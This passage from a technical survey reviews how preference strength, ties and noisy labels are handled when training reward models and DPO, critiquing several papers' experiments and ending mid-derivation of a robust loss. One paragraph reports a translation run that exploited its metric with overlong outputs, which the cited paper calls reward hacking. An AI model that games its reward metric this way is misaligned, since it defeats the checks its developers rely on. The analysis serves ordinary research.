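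For example, suppose 80% of people prefer a response. With binary labels, 80% of annotators answer 1 and the rest answer 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also answer 0.5, then 60% can answer 1 and 40% can answer 0.5, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06. If the scale includes 0.8, everyone can choose it and the variance is zero.

To test this, Liu and colleagues took prompts and responses from a public dataset and had a reward model with 27 billion parameters supply the true preference probabilities. From these they generated labels on several scales, then trained two small models five times on each. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which was not part of the training data:

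| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave scores within about half a point of each other.

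The simulated labels satisfy the assumption by construction. Real annotators say how much better a response is, which need not match the share of people who prefer it. If everyone agrees that a response is slightly better, the true share is close to 1, but a soft label of 0.75 would imply that a quarter of people disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but it requires annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of stating their own, and the experiments didn't test whether they can do that.

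A team could instead measure how often a second annotator agrees with each level and use those rates as soft labels. This would require the raw answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* attempts a similar measurement on HelpSteer3's released answers, in the hidden-annotator test described earlier. The hidden answer matched the direction of the others 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger.

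HelpSteer3's filter guarantees that 100%. Because a pair's three closest answers can't span more than two points, the only split that can pass the filter is two answers of "slightly better" against one in the opposite direction. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether strength predicts agreement. Llama 2's results are better evidence, since its reward model agreed with annotators far more often on pairs they had marked as clearly different.

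### Learning the boundaries

Afsharrad and colleagues trained their ordinal model on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of 12 settings. One version of the model forces the boundaries to be symmetric, so that "Response 1 is much better" covers the same size of reward gap as "Response 2 is much better". Another learns the boundaries on each side separately. A third, the all-threshold loss, drops the probability model and adds a penalty for each boundary that the reward gap is on the wrong side of.

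Averaging their results over the six settings for each benchmark gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, separate sides | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric model did best overall, but its lead over the next-best method was under 2 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench. Each setting had one training run. The main results also don't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show how much any of these methods gained by using preference strength.

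Afsharrad and colleagues compare the symmetric ordinal model with plain Bradley-Terry in one setting. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, and the plain model made 433. They also report that the ordinal model's average error was 87% smaller (0.50 versus 3.83), measuring each error by how much higher the model scored the wrong response. But these sizes are in reward units, and the penalty on boundaries keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would shrink its average error just as much without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would measure each model's errors relative to its typical reward gap.

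The ordinal model can also predict the strength answer. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted boundaries to models already trained with the other losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. They conclude that the model must learn rewards and boundaries together.

Those baselines are suspiciously weak. About 21% of the test pairs have an overall preference of 0, so always predicting 0 would beat every baseline on exact accuracy. Judging by the dataset's overall distribution, it would also be within one level of the correct answer for about 55% of pairs. The ordinal model beats this constant guess on both measures, so it learned something about strength. But the comparison can't show that learning the boundaries afterward can't work, because a properly fitted baseline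 should do at least as well as a constant guess.

In the most informative experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the labels one level up or down at random, which could turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with clean labels and 84.6% after they moved every label. When they instead replaced half the labels with random ones, many of which pointed the wrong way, the average fell to 75.7%. The direction and rough strength of a preference apparently mattered much more than its exact level.

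In the same experiment, moving 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the labels gave average scores of 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6%. The lack of any trend suggests that scores can differ by a few points between runs by chance. The ordinal model's average lead over the other methods is smaller than that.

### Margins in DPO

The simplest way to use strength in DPO is to subtract a margin from the implied reward gap. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) call this DPO with an offset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tests it on HelpSteer3 as one of several baselines, and then adds a second number, q, for each prompt:

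```
loss = −log σ( (implied reward gap − m) / q )
```

The target gap is still m, but a larger q weakens the push on the model when its gap is below m. With a gap of 1 and an m of 3, the push is 1.96 if q is 0.5, 0.88 if q is 1, and 0.37 if q is 2. The idea is that some prompts produce noisier judgments than others, perhaps because they are vague, and those prompts should have less influence when the model falls short.

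To learn q, the method splits the training prompts into five groups and trains five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model then scores the pairs it did not train on. A small network learns to predict, from the prompt, the q between 0.5 and 2 that best fits these scores and their margins. The final model trains with those values fixed. The best-performing version also divides each response's log ratio by its length in tokens, so a margin means about the same for short and long responses.

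The table shows how often responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat those from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, according to a reward model. The strength label k runs from 1 to 3, and brackets give 95% intervals where available.

| Method | Win rate over DPO |
|---|---|
| Soft label of σ(2.2k) | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) |
| Offset of 0.75k | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Margin of k | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
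| Margin of k and learned q | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| Margin of k and length normalization | 56.6% |
| SimPO, which uses length normalization but no strength | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Margin of k, length normalization and learned q | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

The offset and the margin are the same loss with different multipliers, and the data don't show a clear difference between them. With a smaller Llama model, they won 51.4% and 50.6% of comparisons, neither clearly better than ordinary DPO. A margin by itself therefore gave a small gain at best. The soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO, but the values used (0.90, 0.99 and 0.999) were too close to hard labels to test the idea well.

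SimPO, which ignores strength, did better than the margin with length normalization, so the table doesn't show that strength was necessary. The learned q made a clearer difference. In 57.7% of direct comparisons (54.3–61.0), the full method beat the version with q fixed at 1. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length. The version with q fixed at 1 won 17.8%, ordinary DPO 16.4% and SimPO 15.3%.

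These results come from one random seed. The five auxiliary models also needed 1,133 training updates between them, compared with 150 for the final model, and the paper doesn't compare methods at equal total training compute.

The learned q may not measure how uncertain annotators were, either. The paper proves that a single comparison can't separate q from the reward gap, and more than 97% of HelpSteer3's prompts have only one pair of responses. Only 12 prompts have the pattern of comparisons that the proof requires. The network addresses this by sharing information between similar prompts, but a high q could instead mark the kinds of prompt on which the auxiliary models did badly. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't separate annotators' uncertainty from other causes of the auxiliary models' errors.

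### When to train on strength

Preference strength is most useful when it helps the model rely less on doubtful labels. This is likely in a small dataset with one label per pair, where a model trained with the plain loss can't otherwise distinguish confident judgments from near guesses. In a large dataset, the model can learn from many similar pairs that people barely agree, which may be why Meta's margin helped less as its data grew. Strength ratings can also help compare the sizes of improvements on different prompts, but only if "much better" means a similar amount on each, and none of the reward-model experiments above tested that.

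Preference strength adds error when the levels mean different things to different annotators. Suppose one firm's annotators split their answers evenly between "slightly better" and "better", and another firm's annotators split theirs evenly between "better" and "much better", although both see the same range of quality. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first firm's judgments have an average weight of 1.5 and the second firm's 2.5. The model then learns mostly from the second firm for no good reason. The two firms that annotated HelpSteer3 differed in this way, though their prompts may have differed too.

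If annotators saw similar prompts, a team can correct for this by scaling the weights so that each annotator's average is 1. An ordinal model could learn separate boundaries for each annotator if each gave enough answers. Either correction needs the individual answers, because a combined score doesn't show who used which level.

Weighting is the most sensible method to try first for a reward model. It takes one extra multiplication, doesn't change the reward scale and did best in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Keeping the average weight at 1 prevents the weights from raising the effective learning rate. A margin needs more care, starting with a check of what reward gaps the plain model reaches. An ordinal model is a better choice if the team also wants to predict preference strength or has no basis for deciding how far apart the strength levels are.

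Two easy controls would show whether strength is responsible for an improvement. The first is to remove the slight preferences and train with the plain loss. The second is to shuffle the strength answers among the pairs while keeping the direction of every preference unchanged. If the model does equally well with shuffled strengths, the gain came from the form of the loss. This is a real possibility, because some of the wrong strength comparisons in Chittepu and colleagues' results did no harm or even helped.

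## Training with ties

A tie is evidence that two responses deserve about the same score. The ordinary pairwise loss can't use this evidence because it always pushes a pair's scores apart. A team with tied pairs can drop them, pick a winner for each at random, give them a soft label of 0.5, or train with a preference model in which a tie is a third outcome.

Dropping ties, as Llama 3's developers did with similar responses, keeps arbitrary labels out of the loss, but it also lets the model learn a large reward gap between two equally good responses. Picking a random winner keeps the pair but falsely labels one response as better, an error that cancels out only over many similar pairs. A label of 0.5 has the same average effect without the randomness, since its loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

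### Two models with a third outcome

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that people can't detect very small differences. An annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise, and calls a tie if the result lies between −a and a. With the same noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, this gives

```
P(win)  = σ(gap − a)
P(loss) = σ(−gap − a)
P(tie)  = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)
```

This is the ordinal model with three possible answers. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the margin loss with a margin of a. Statisticians usually write the threshold as ν = e^a, so when ν = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

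Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a property of Bradley-Terry, that the odds of a win against a loss are e^gap. Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property. Davidson keeps it and adds the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

```
P(win) / P(loss) = e^gap
P(tie) = 2ν · √( P(win) · P(loss) )
```

It follows that P(loss) is e^(−gap) times P(win), and P(tie) is 2ν · e^(−gap/2) times P(win). Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

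```
P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap) + 2ν · e^(−gap/2))
```

Chen, Yang and colleagues built both models into DPO and chose ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. With either choice, two equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 2, the win probability is σ(2 − 1.10) = 0.71 under Rao-Kupper and 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.736) = 0.53 under Davidson.

| Model | Gap | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
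| Bradley-Terry | 0 | 50% | n/a | 50% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry | 2 | 88% | n/a | 12% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |

Ties become less likely as the gap grows in both models, but more slowly in Davidson's.

### How each option changes the learned gap

Suppose annotators follow one of these models and the true gap between two responses is 2. With many votes on similar pairs, a reward model would learn the following gaps:

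| Treatment of ties | If annotators follow Rao-Kupper | If annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them, train with Bradley-Terry | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Random winner or label of 0.5, train with Bradley-Terry | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Train with the model that annotators follow | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping ties does no harm in the Davidson column, because Davidson's model becomes exactly Bradley-Terry once we set the ties aside (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). Under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the gap, because it removes only the small perceived differences from the data.

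Counting a tie as half a win for each side shrinks the gap in both columns. With Davidson's ν at 1, it halves every gap, which a team can undo by also halving β. Under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, very small gaps shrink by a quarter and large ones by at most 0.51 in absolute terms, so no single change to β corrects them all.

Davidson's model with ν = 1 is also simpler than it looks, because its probabilities factor:

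```
P(win) = σ(gap/2)²
P(tie) = 2 · σ(gap/2) · σ(−gap/2)
```

These are the results we would get if two annotators each saw half the gap and voted independently, with a split vote counting as a tie. Taking logarithms gives twice the ordinary loss at half the gap, with ties labeled 0.5, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. The Davidson version of DPO at a given β is therefore ordinary DPO with half the β, twice the loss and a soft label of 0.5 for ties.

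On a tied pair with a current gap of 2, the push on the gap is −0.38 with a label of 0.5, −0.23 with Davidson and −0.67 with Rao-Kupper. At a gap of 0, all three pushes are 0. DPO usually starts with every implied gap at 0, so a tie has no effect until training on other pairs opens a gap between its two responses. The tie then pushes that gap back toward 0.

### Tests with ties built from automatic scores

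Chen and colleagues tested ordinary DPO and the two tie models on summarization and on translation from Chinese and French into English. No human annotator declared any of the pairs a tie. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two distinct translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of all pairs were ties.

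For summarization, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO on OpenAI's summary comparisons. For each prompt, they labeled the pair with the smallest implied reward gap a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties. Ordinary DPO requires a winner for every pair, so when training it on ties they used the summary already marked as chosen or, in translation, the output with the slightly higher BLEURT score.

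The researchers trained each version at several values of β and measured its KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence is 0 if the two models give responses the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. They used a reward model to judge the summaries against 256 written by people.

| Training | Best BLEURT, Chinese to English | KL at that score | Summary win rate at a KL of 6 to 8 | Best summary win rate |
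|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 64.8% | 71.5% |

(Where several runs share the best BLEURT score, the table gives the lowest KL. It leaves out a run of DPO on clear pairs that scored 67.7 with translations three times as long as the references.)

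Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered its best results. Training with the tie models, Davidson and Rao-Kupper, produced Chinese translations that scored as well as those from DPO on clear pairs alone, and kept the model much closer to its reference. At a similar KL, the tie models' win rate on summaries was also about 6 points higher. When the model could drift further, Davidson only matched DPO on clear pairs and Rao-Kupper did worse. Each result comes from one training run, and a win rate over 256 summaries has a standard error of about 3 points.

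Chen and colleagues conclude that the tie models avoid the loss of performance, but their French results are less favorable. The methods' best BLEURT scores there were nearly the same, between 76.4 and 76.6. On BLEU and COMET, two other automatic metrics, ordinary DPO did about equally well with and without ties, and both tie models did slightly worse. At β = 1.2, Rao-Kupper's translations were 57% longer than the references and scored lower on COMET than the untrained model's. This is reward hacking by the paper's definition, in which a model exploits flaws in the metric. Chen and colleagues treat a large KL as a good indicator of reward hacking, but this run had a KL of only 12.

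Training with ties helped most clearly on held-out pairs of translations. At β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average gap near 0, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so it strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, in no consistent direction. The standard deviation fell to 4.8 when ordinary DPO was also trained on ties, to 2.0 with Davidson, and to 1.3 with Rao-Kupper. The tie models also classified pairs as clear or tied more accurately. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, which picks the likelier of the two labels, accuracy was 60.1% for DPO trained only on clear pairs and 73.1% for the Rao-Kupper version, compared with 50% for guessing.

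Davidson's model with ν = 1 amounts to a soft label of 0.5, so these experiments also tested that simple rule, although the paper doesn't present them that way. The main difference from ordinary DPO on the same data is that tied pairs no longer have an arbitrary winner. Reversing all the winners in the tied summary pairs changed ordinary DPO's win rate from 58.6% to 60.9%, which is within the margin of error and confirms that the winners were close to arbitrary.

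Rao-Kupper also gives every clear pair a margin of 1.10, which makes its results harder to interpret. No run used that margin without ties, so the margin may account for some of the improvement.

These constructed ties may differ from ties that people would declare. Every source sentence supplied exactly one tied pair, even if its two closest translations differed noticeably. Two translations can also have the same BLEURT score when one is fluent but wrong and the other is clumsy but accurate, and a reader might strongly prefer one of them.

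### Recovering ties from forced choices

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) consider datasets whose annotators had no tie option. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. From this they derive the shrinkage in the Rao-Kupper column above, and they propose a correction that doesn't require new labels.

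The printed correction goes in the wrong direction. The labels reflect shrunken gaps, so the algorithm should shrink the model's gap before passing it to the Bradley-Terry loss, but it enlarges the gap. With a true gap of 2 and ν = 3, ordinary training would learn a gap of 1.61, and the printed algorithm about 1.28.

This correction still gave better results than ordinary DPO in experiments. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a model with 160 million parameters ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly with ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. In comparisons against ordinary DPO that had a winner, a larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another. If these gains are real, they must come from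 something other than recovering the true gap.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained on explicit ties, but AI models supplied the labels. Of more than 160,000 dialogue pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 marked 3,553 (about 2%). Both shares are far below the share of draws in public arenas. The researchers then trained a language model on mixtures with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a Rao-Kupper version. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and its win rate was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

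That last result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from ties. If training starts from the reference model, every tied pair has a gap of 0 and produces no gradient, so the Rao-Kupper version would have stayed identical to the starting model. The judges were in effect comparing the starting model with one that DPO had trained on nearly arbitrary winners. The result is good evidence that training on arbitrary winners does harm, but dropping the ties would also have avoided that harm.

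Both papers list the lack of human-labeled ties as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained on ties that MultiPref's annotators declared, but their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response and uses neither Rao-Kupper nor Davidson. Their results therefore don't show which of those two models fits human ties better.

### Reasons to prefer a simple rule

If every item meets every other item equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items as a points table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. Firth and colleagues note that this holds whatever the value of the tie parameter. In a balanced tournament between language models, counting points therefore gives the same ranking as Davidson's model. Preference datasets are rarely balanced, so a reward model could still benefit from using Davidson's model.

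Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, found that Davidson's model fitted much worse than simple rules for handling ties. Wainer measured fit with WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). The data were test results for 16 classification algorithms on 132 datasets. Two algorithms tied on a dataset if the difference in their accuracy was small compared with its variation between test runs.

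| Treatment of ties | WAIC | Observed values inside the 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| A full win for each side | 760 | 95% |
| Half a win for each side | 774 | 92% |
| Drop ties | 824 | 85% |
| Davidson's model | 4,730 | 38% |

Wainer calls Davidson's poor fit unexpected, but there are two reasons to doubt that the model itself caused it. Davidson's model had to predict the number of ties and wins, while the simple rules predicted only wins, so their WAIC scores were computed on different data. The paper also labels Davidson's win probability as the probability of winning "given no tie", although the formula gives the overall probability of winning. If the software used it as labeled, two equal algorithms would each have less than a 50% chance of winning a comparison that had a winner, which would produce a bad fit on almost any data.

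Both tie models use one ν for every prompt, which is a more serious weakness for language models. With ν at 3 or 1, no pair can have a tie probability above 50%, but *PRIMEAPE*'s English annotators called nearly every pair a tie on safety. If easy prompts produce more ties, as Tang and colleagues found, a single ν will be too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones.

A team can at least estimate ν from its own data. If annotators call a tie on a share t of pairs that are known to be equally good, such as near-identical responses mixed in as a check, then

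```
Rao-Kupper:  ν = (1 + t) / (1 − t)
Davidson:    ν = t / (1 − t)
```

If t is 0.8, ν is 9 for Rao-Kupper and 4 for Davidson. Each criterion should have its own value. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) does something similar for an AI judge that lists how two texts differ. It treats a feature going unmentioned as a third outcome and gives each feature its own baseline rate of being mentioned.

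### A rule for each kind of tie

For pairs marked **equally good**, the team should use a soft label of 0.5 in both reward models and DPO. This takes one line of code and, apart from the change in β, matches the Davidson version that Chen and colleagues tested. Ties keep a model closer to its reference, so the team should retune β after adding them. Rao-Kupper is worth trying if the team has measured how often annotators call equal responses a tie, or already trains an ordinal model.

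When two responses are **equally bad**, a label of 0.5 makes their scores equal but doesn't make them low. In DPO, the label only constrains the ratio of their likelihoods, so both responses could become more likely. The best remedy is to add a third, acceptable response. In the earlier example about the time in Singapore, adding a correct answer would give two clear pairs, each with a wrong answer as the rejected response. The tie can then stay in the data with a label of 0.5.

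Without a third response, a team using DPO should drop the pair. It could instead mark both responses as undesirable and train with a method such as KTO, which Chen and colleagues mention as learning from unpaired data. A team training a reward model can keep the tie if it also trains the model on a separate label that marks each response as unacceptable.

When some annotators call a tie and others pick a side, each tie should count as half a vote for each response. If two annotators prefer Response 1, one prefers Response 2 and two call a tie, the soft label for Response 1 is (2 + 1)/5, or 0.6.

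When annotators' votes are split and none are ties, the vote share is a good training target. For the two-to-one splits behind HelpSteer3's scores of 0, the response with two votes gets a target of 0.67.

**Ties with a follow-up choice.** If annotators who call a tie also say which response they would choose if forced, the team can check how often a new annotator agrees with those choices. If agreement is 60%, a label of 0.6 for the chosen response is reasonable, but at 50% the choices carry no information and the label should stay at 0.5.

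**No judgment.** Leave out answers such as "can't tell", "not qualified" and "skip".

**Ties inferred from close scores.** It is best to have people judge a random sample of the pairs with close automatic scores before training on them as ties. If annotators usually prefer the same response in a pair, the score is missing something that matters to them, and a label of 0.5 would train the model to ignore it.

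## Correcting or removing labels that may be wrong

Flags based on annotators' own answers require several votes per pair or an annotator who says they are unsure. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair and no record of whether the annotator was unsure, so teams use models to look for labels that may be wrong. They can then correct those labels, remove the pairs, or leave the data unchanged and train with a loss that allows for errors.

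### How models produce flags

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each with the pairs in a different random order. (This Fudan University group is not the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer.) For each pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps, measured as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

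Three of their examples cover the range:

| User's request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test efficiently | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running the user wants | Asks what kind of program the user wants | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

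The first label looks like a mistake, and the second pair is close to a tie. The standard deviation measures how much the ten models disagreed. It was highest for pairs with very negative or very positive gaps, so a high standard deviation alone doesn't identify a wrong label.

Training loss ranks pairs the same way as the reward gap, because −log σ(gap) rises as the gap falls. High loss can flag a wrong label because neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so the loss on a wrong label often stays high for longer. A large model may eventually memorize the wrong label, which hides the error, so scoring each pair with a model that wasn't trained on it is safer.

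A team can also score both responses with an AI judge and flag the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Or it can run several public reward models trained on other data and flag the pair if most of them score the rejected response higher.

### Flag rates are not error rates

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier's predictions contradict, on five datasets:

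| Dataset | Labels checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP, built from Reddit votes | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The rate for Anthropic's dialogues is 39% here and was about 25% with the ten reward models, so it depends heavily on the method. Pan and colleagues' approach also evaluates one response at a time. Applying it to a preference pair means labeling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, but the rejected response may be good and only slightly worse. A classifier could then predict "good" for the rejected response even though the annotator compared the two correctly. This may partly explain the high rates for Anthropic's dialogues and SHP, whose labels rank two responses.

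Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence that their flags identify wrong labels. They had GPT-4 label a validation set and sorted its pairs by average reward gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% where gaps were near zero and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The models trained on data from the lowest-scoring fifth did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and flipping the labels in that fifth made the models much more accurate.

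Genuine minority opinions would produce the same results. Suppose 75% of people prefer detailed answers, 25% prefer brief ones, and nobody makes a mistake. With one label per pair, about a quarter of the labels would favor brief answers. The ten reward models would learn the majority preference and flag the minority labels. A model trained only on the minority labels would do worse than guessing, and flipping those labels would fix this. GPT-4 would also reject the minority labels if it favored detailed answers.

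### What to do with flagged pairs

Suppose a model flags 1,000 pairs, and 400 of them really have the wrong label. The options then compare as follows:

| Treatment | Wrong labels in training | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 400 | Nothing |
| Drop | 0 | 600 correct labels |
| Flip | 600 | Nothing, but it adds errors |
| Weight of 0.25 | 400, with the influence of 100 | 600 correct labels have the influence of 150 |
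| Relabel by people | Few, if the annotators are careful | 1,000 new judgments |

Flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. If a team knows that 40% of them are wrong, it can instead give each recorded winner a soft label of 0.6. It can also change the loss, which applies to the whole dataset and needs no flags.

Dropping flagged examples is the safest choice when the team can't estimate how many flags are right. But if models mostly flag difficult prompts and minority opinions, the remaining data will contain fewer of both.

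Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for each training pair from a small set of trusted comparisons. They set every weight to 1 and train a reward model. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights to lower that loss, and continue. One version calculates the weights from a numerical representation of the text, so it can also weight new pairs.

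To test this, Driss and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 155,577 comparisons by visitors to the public site Arena. Their trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in math, science and coding, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. Loss on separate comparisons of the same kind was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. Without weights, it was about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair even odds.

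A low weight doesn't mean a label is wrong. A correct judgment about a poem may get a low weight because it doesn't help the model judge math answers. Such weights are useful for building a specialized reward model, but a team shouldn't store them as noise flags.

### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) made the broadest comparison, testing 13 ways of cleaning Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each version of each dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it further with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the final model's responses.

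The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models reject the label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reject it: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reject it: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
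| GPT-4o rejects it: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects it: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the prompts with the most topic tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Yeh and Li tested five kinds of flag on four datasets, both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 cases, while flipping did so in only 3. Removing pairs that most of the six reward models rejected gave the best score on every dataset. These results qualify Wang and colleagues' more favorable results with flipping from the year before.

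Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the reward models had rejected, and what they found suggests why flipping did badly. Many of the pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the labels were already correct.

Majority removal also worked fairly well in other settings. Across five base models and four datasets, it raised the average score in 15 of 20 cases. It did so in all ten cases on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of the ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. When Yeh and Li kept Llama 3 as the base model and varied the training algorithm, removal helped in 30 of 32 cases.

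It is less clear that these gains came from removing wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models reject cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing all the pairs that most of them reject, which include the unanimous cases, raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone can't easily explain this. The main results have no error bars, so the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

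Choosing prompts by their number of topic tags, without looking at the labels, improved the score on three of the four datasets. Cleaning also changed the imitation stage. Removing a pair takes its chosen response out of that stage, and flipping a pair makes the model imitate the response that the annotator rejected, so some of the harm from flipping may have happened before DPO began.

Yeh and Li also report how often a model trained on cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data, with GPT-4o as the judge. If ties count in full, as the name "win-tie rate" suggests, two equally good models would both score above 50%. The average reward is therefore easier to interpret, but it comes from another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six used to clean the data. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, the benchmark can't measure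 how many flags were false alarms.

### Two losses that allow for random errors

A team can also allow for errors without deciding which labels are wrong. Let d be the score of the truly better response minus the score of the other, and let L(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss. Suppose each label is flipped with probability e, whatever the pair contains.

Label smoothing gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − e instead of 1. For a correctly labeled pair, the loss is

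```
smoothed(d) = (1 − e) · L(d) + e · L(−d)
```

With e = 0.2 and a gap of 1, L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313, so the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513. It is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − e, which here is a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and training shrinks any gap larger than that.

Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

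```
robust(d) = [ (1 − e) · L(d) − e · L(−d) ] / (1 − 2e)
```

With the same numbers, this is (0.251 − 0.263) / 0.6 = −0.020. The loss is useful because it averages to the ordinary loss on correct labels. A label is correct with probability 1 − e, which gives robust(d), and flipped with probability e, which gives robust(−d). The average is

```
(1 − e) · robust(d) + e · robust(−d)
    = [ (1 − e)² · L(d) − e(1 − e) · L(−d)
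        + e(1 − e) · L(−d) − e² · L(d) ] / (1 − 2e)
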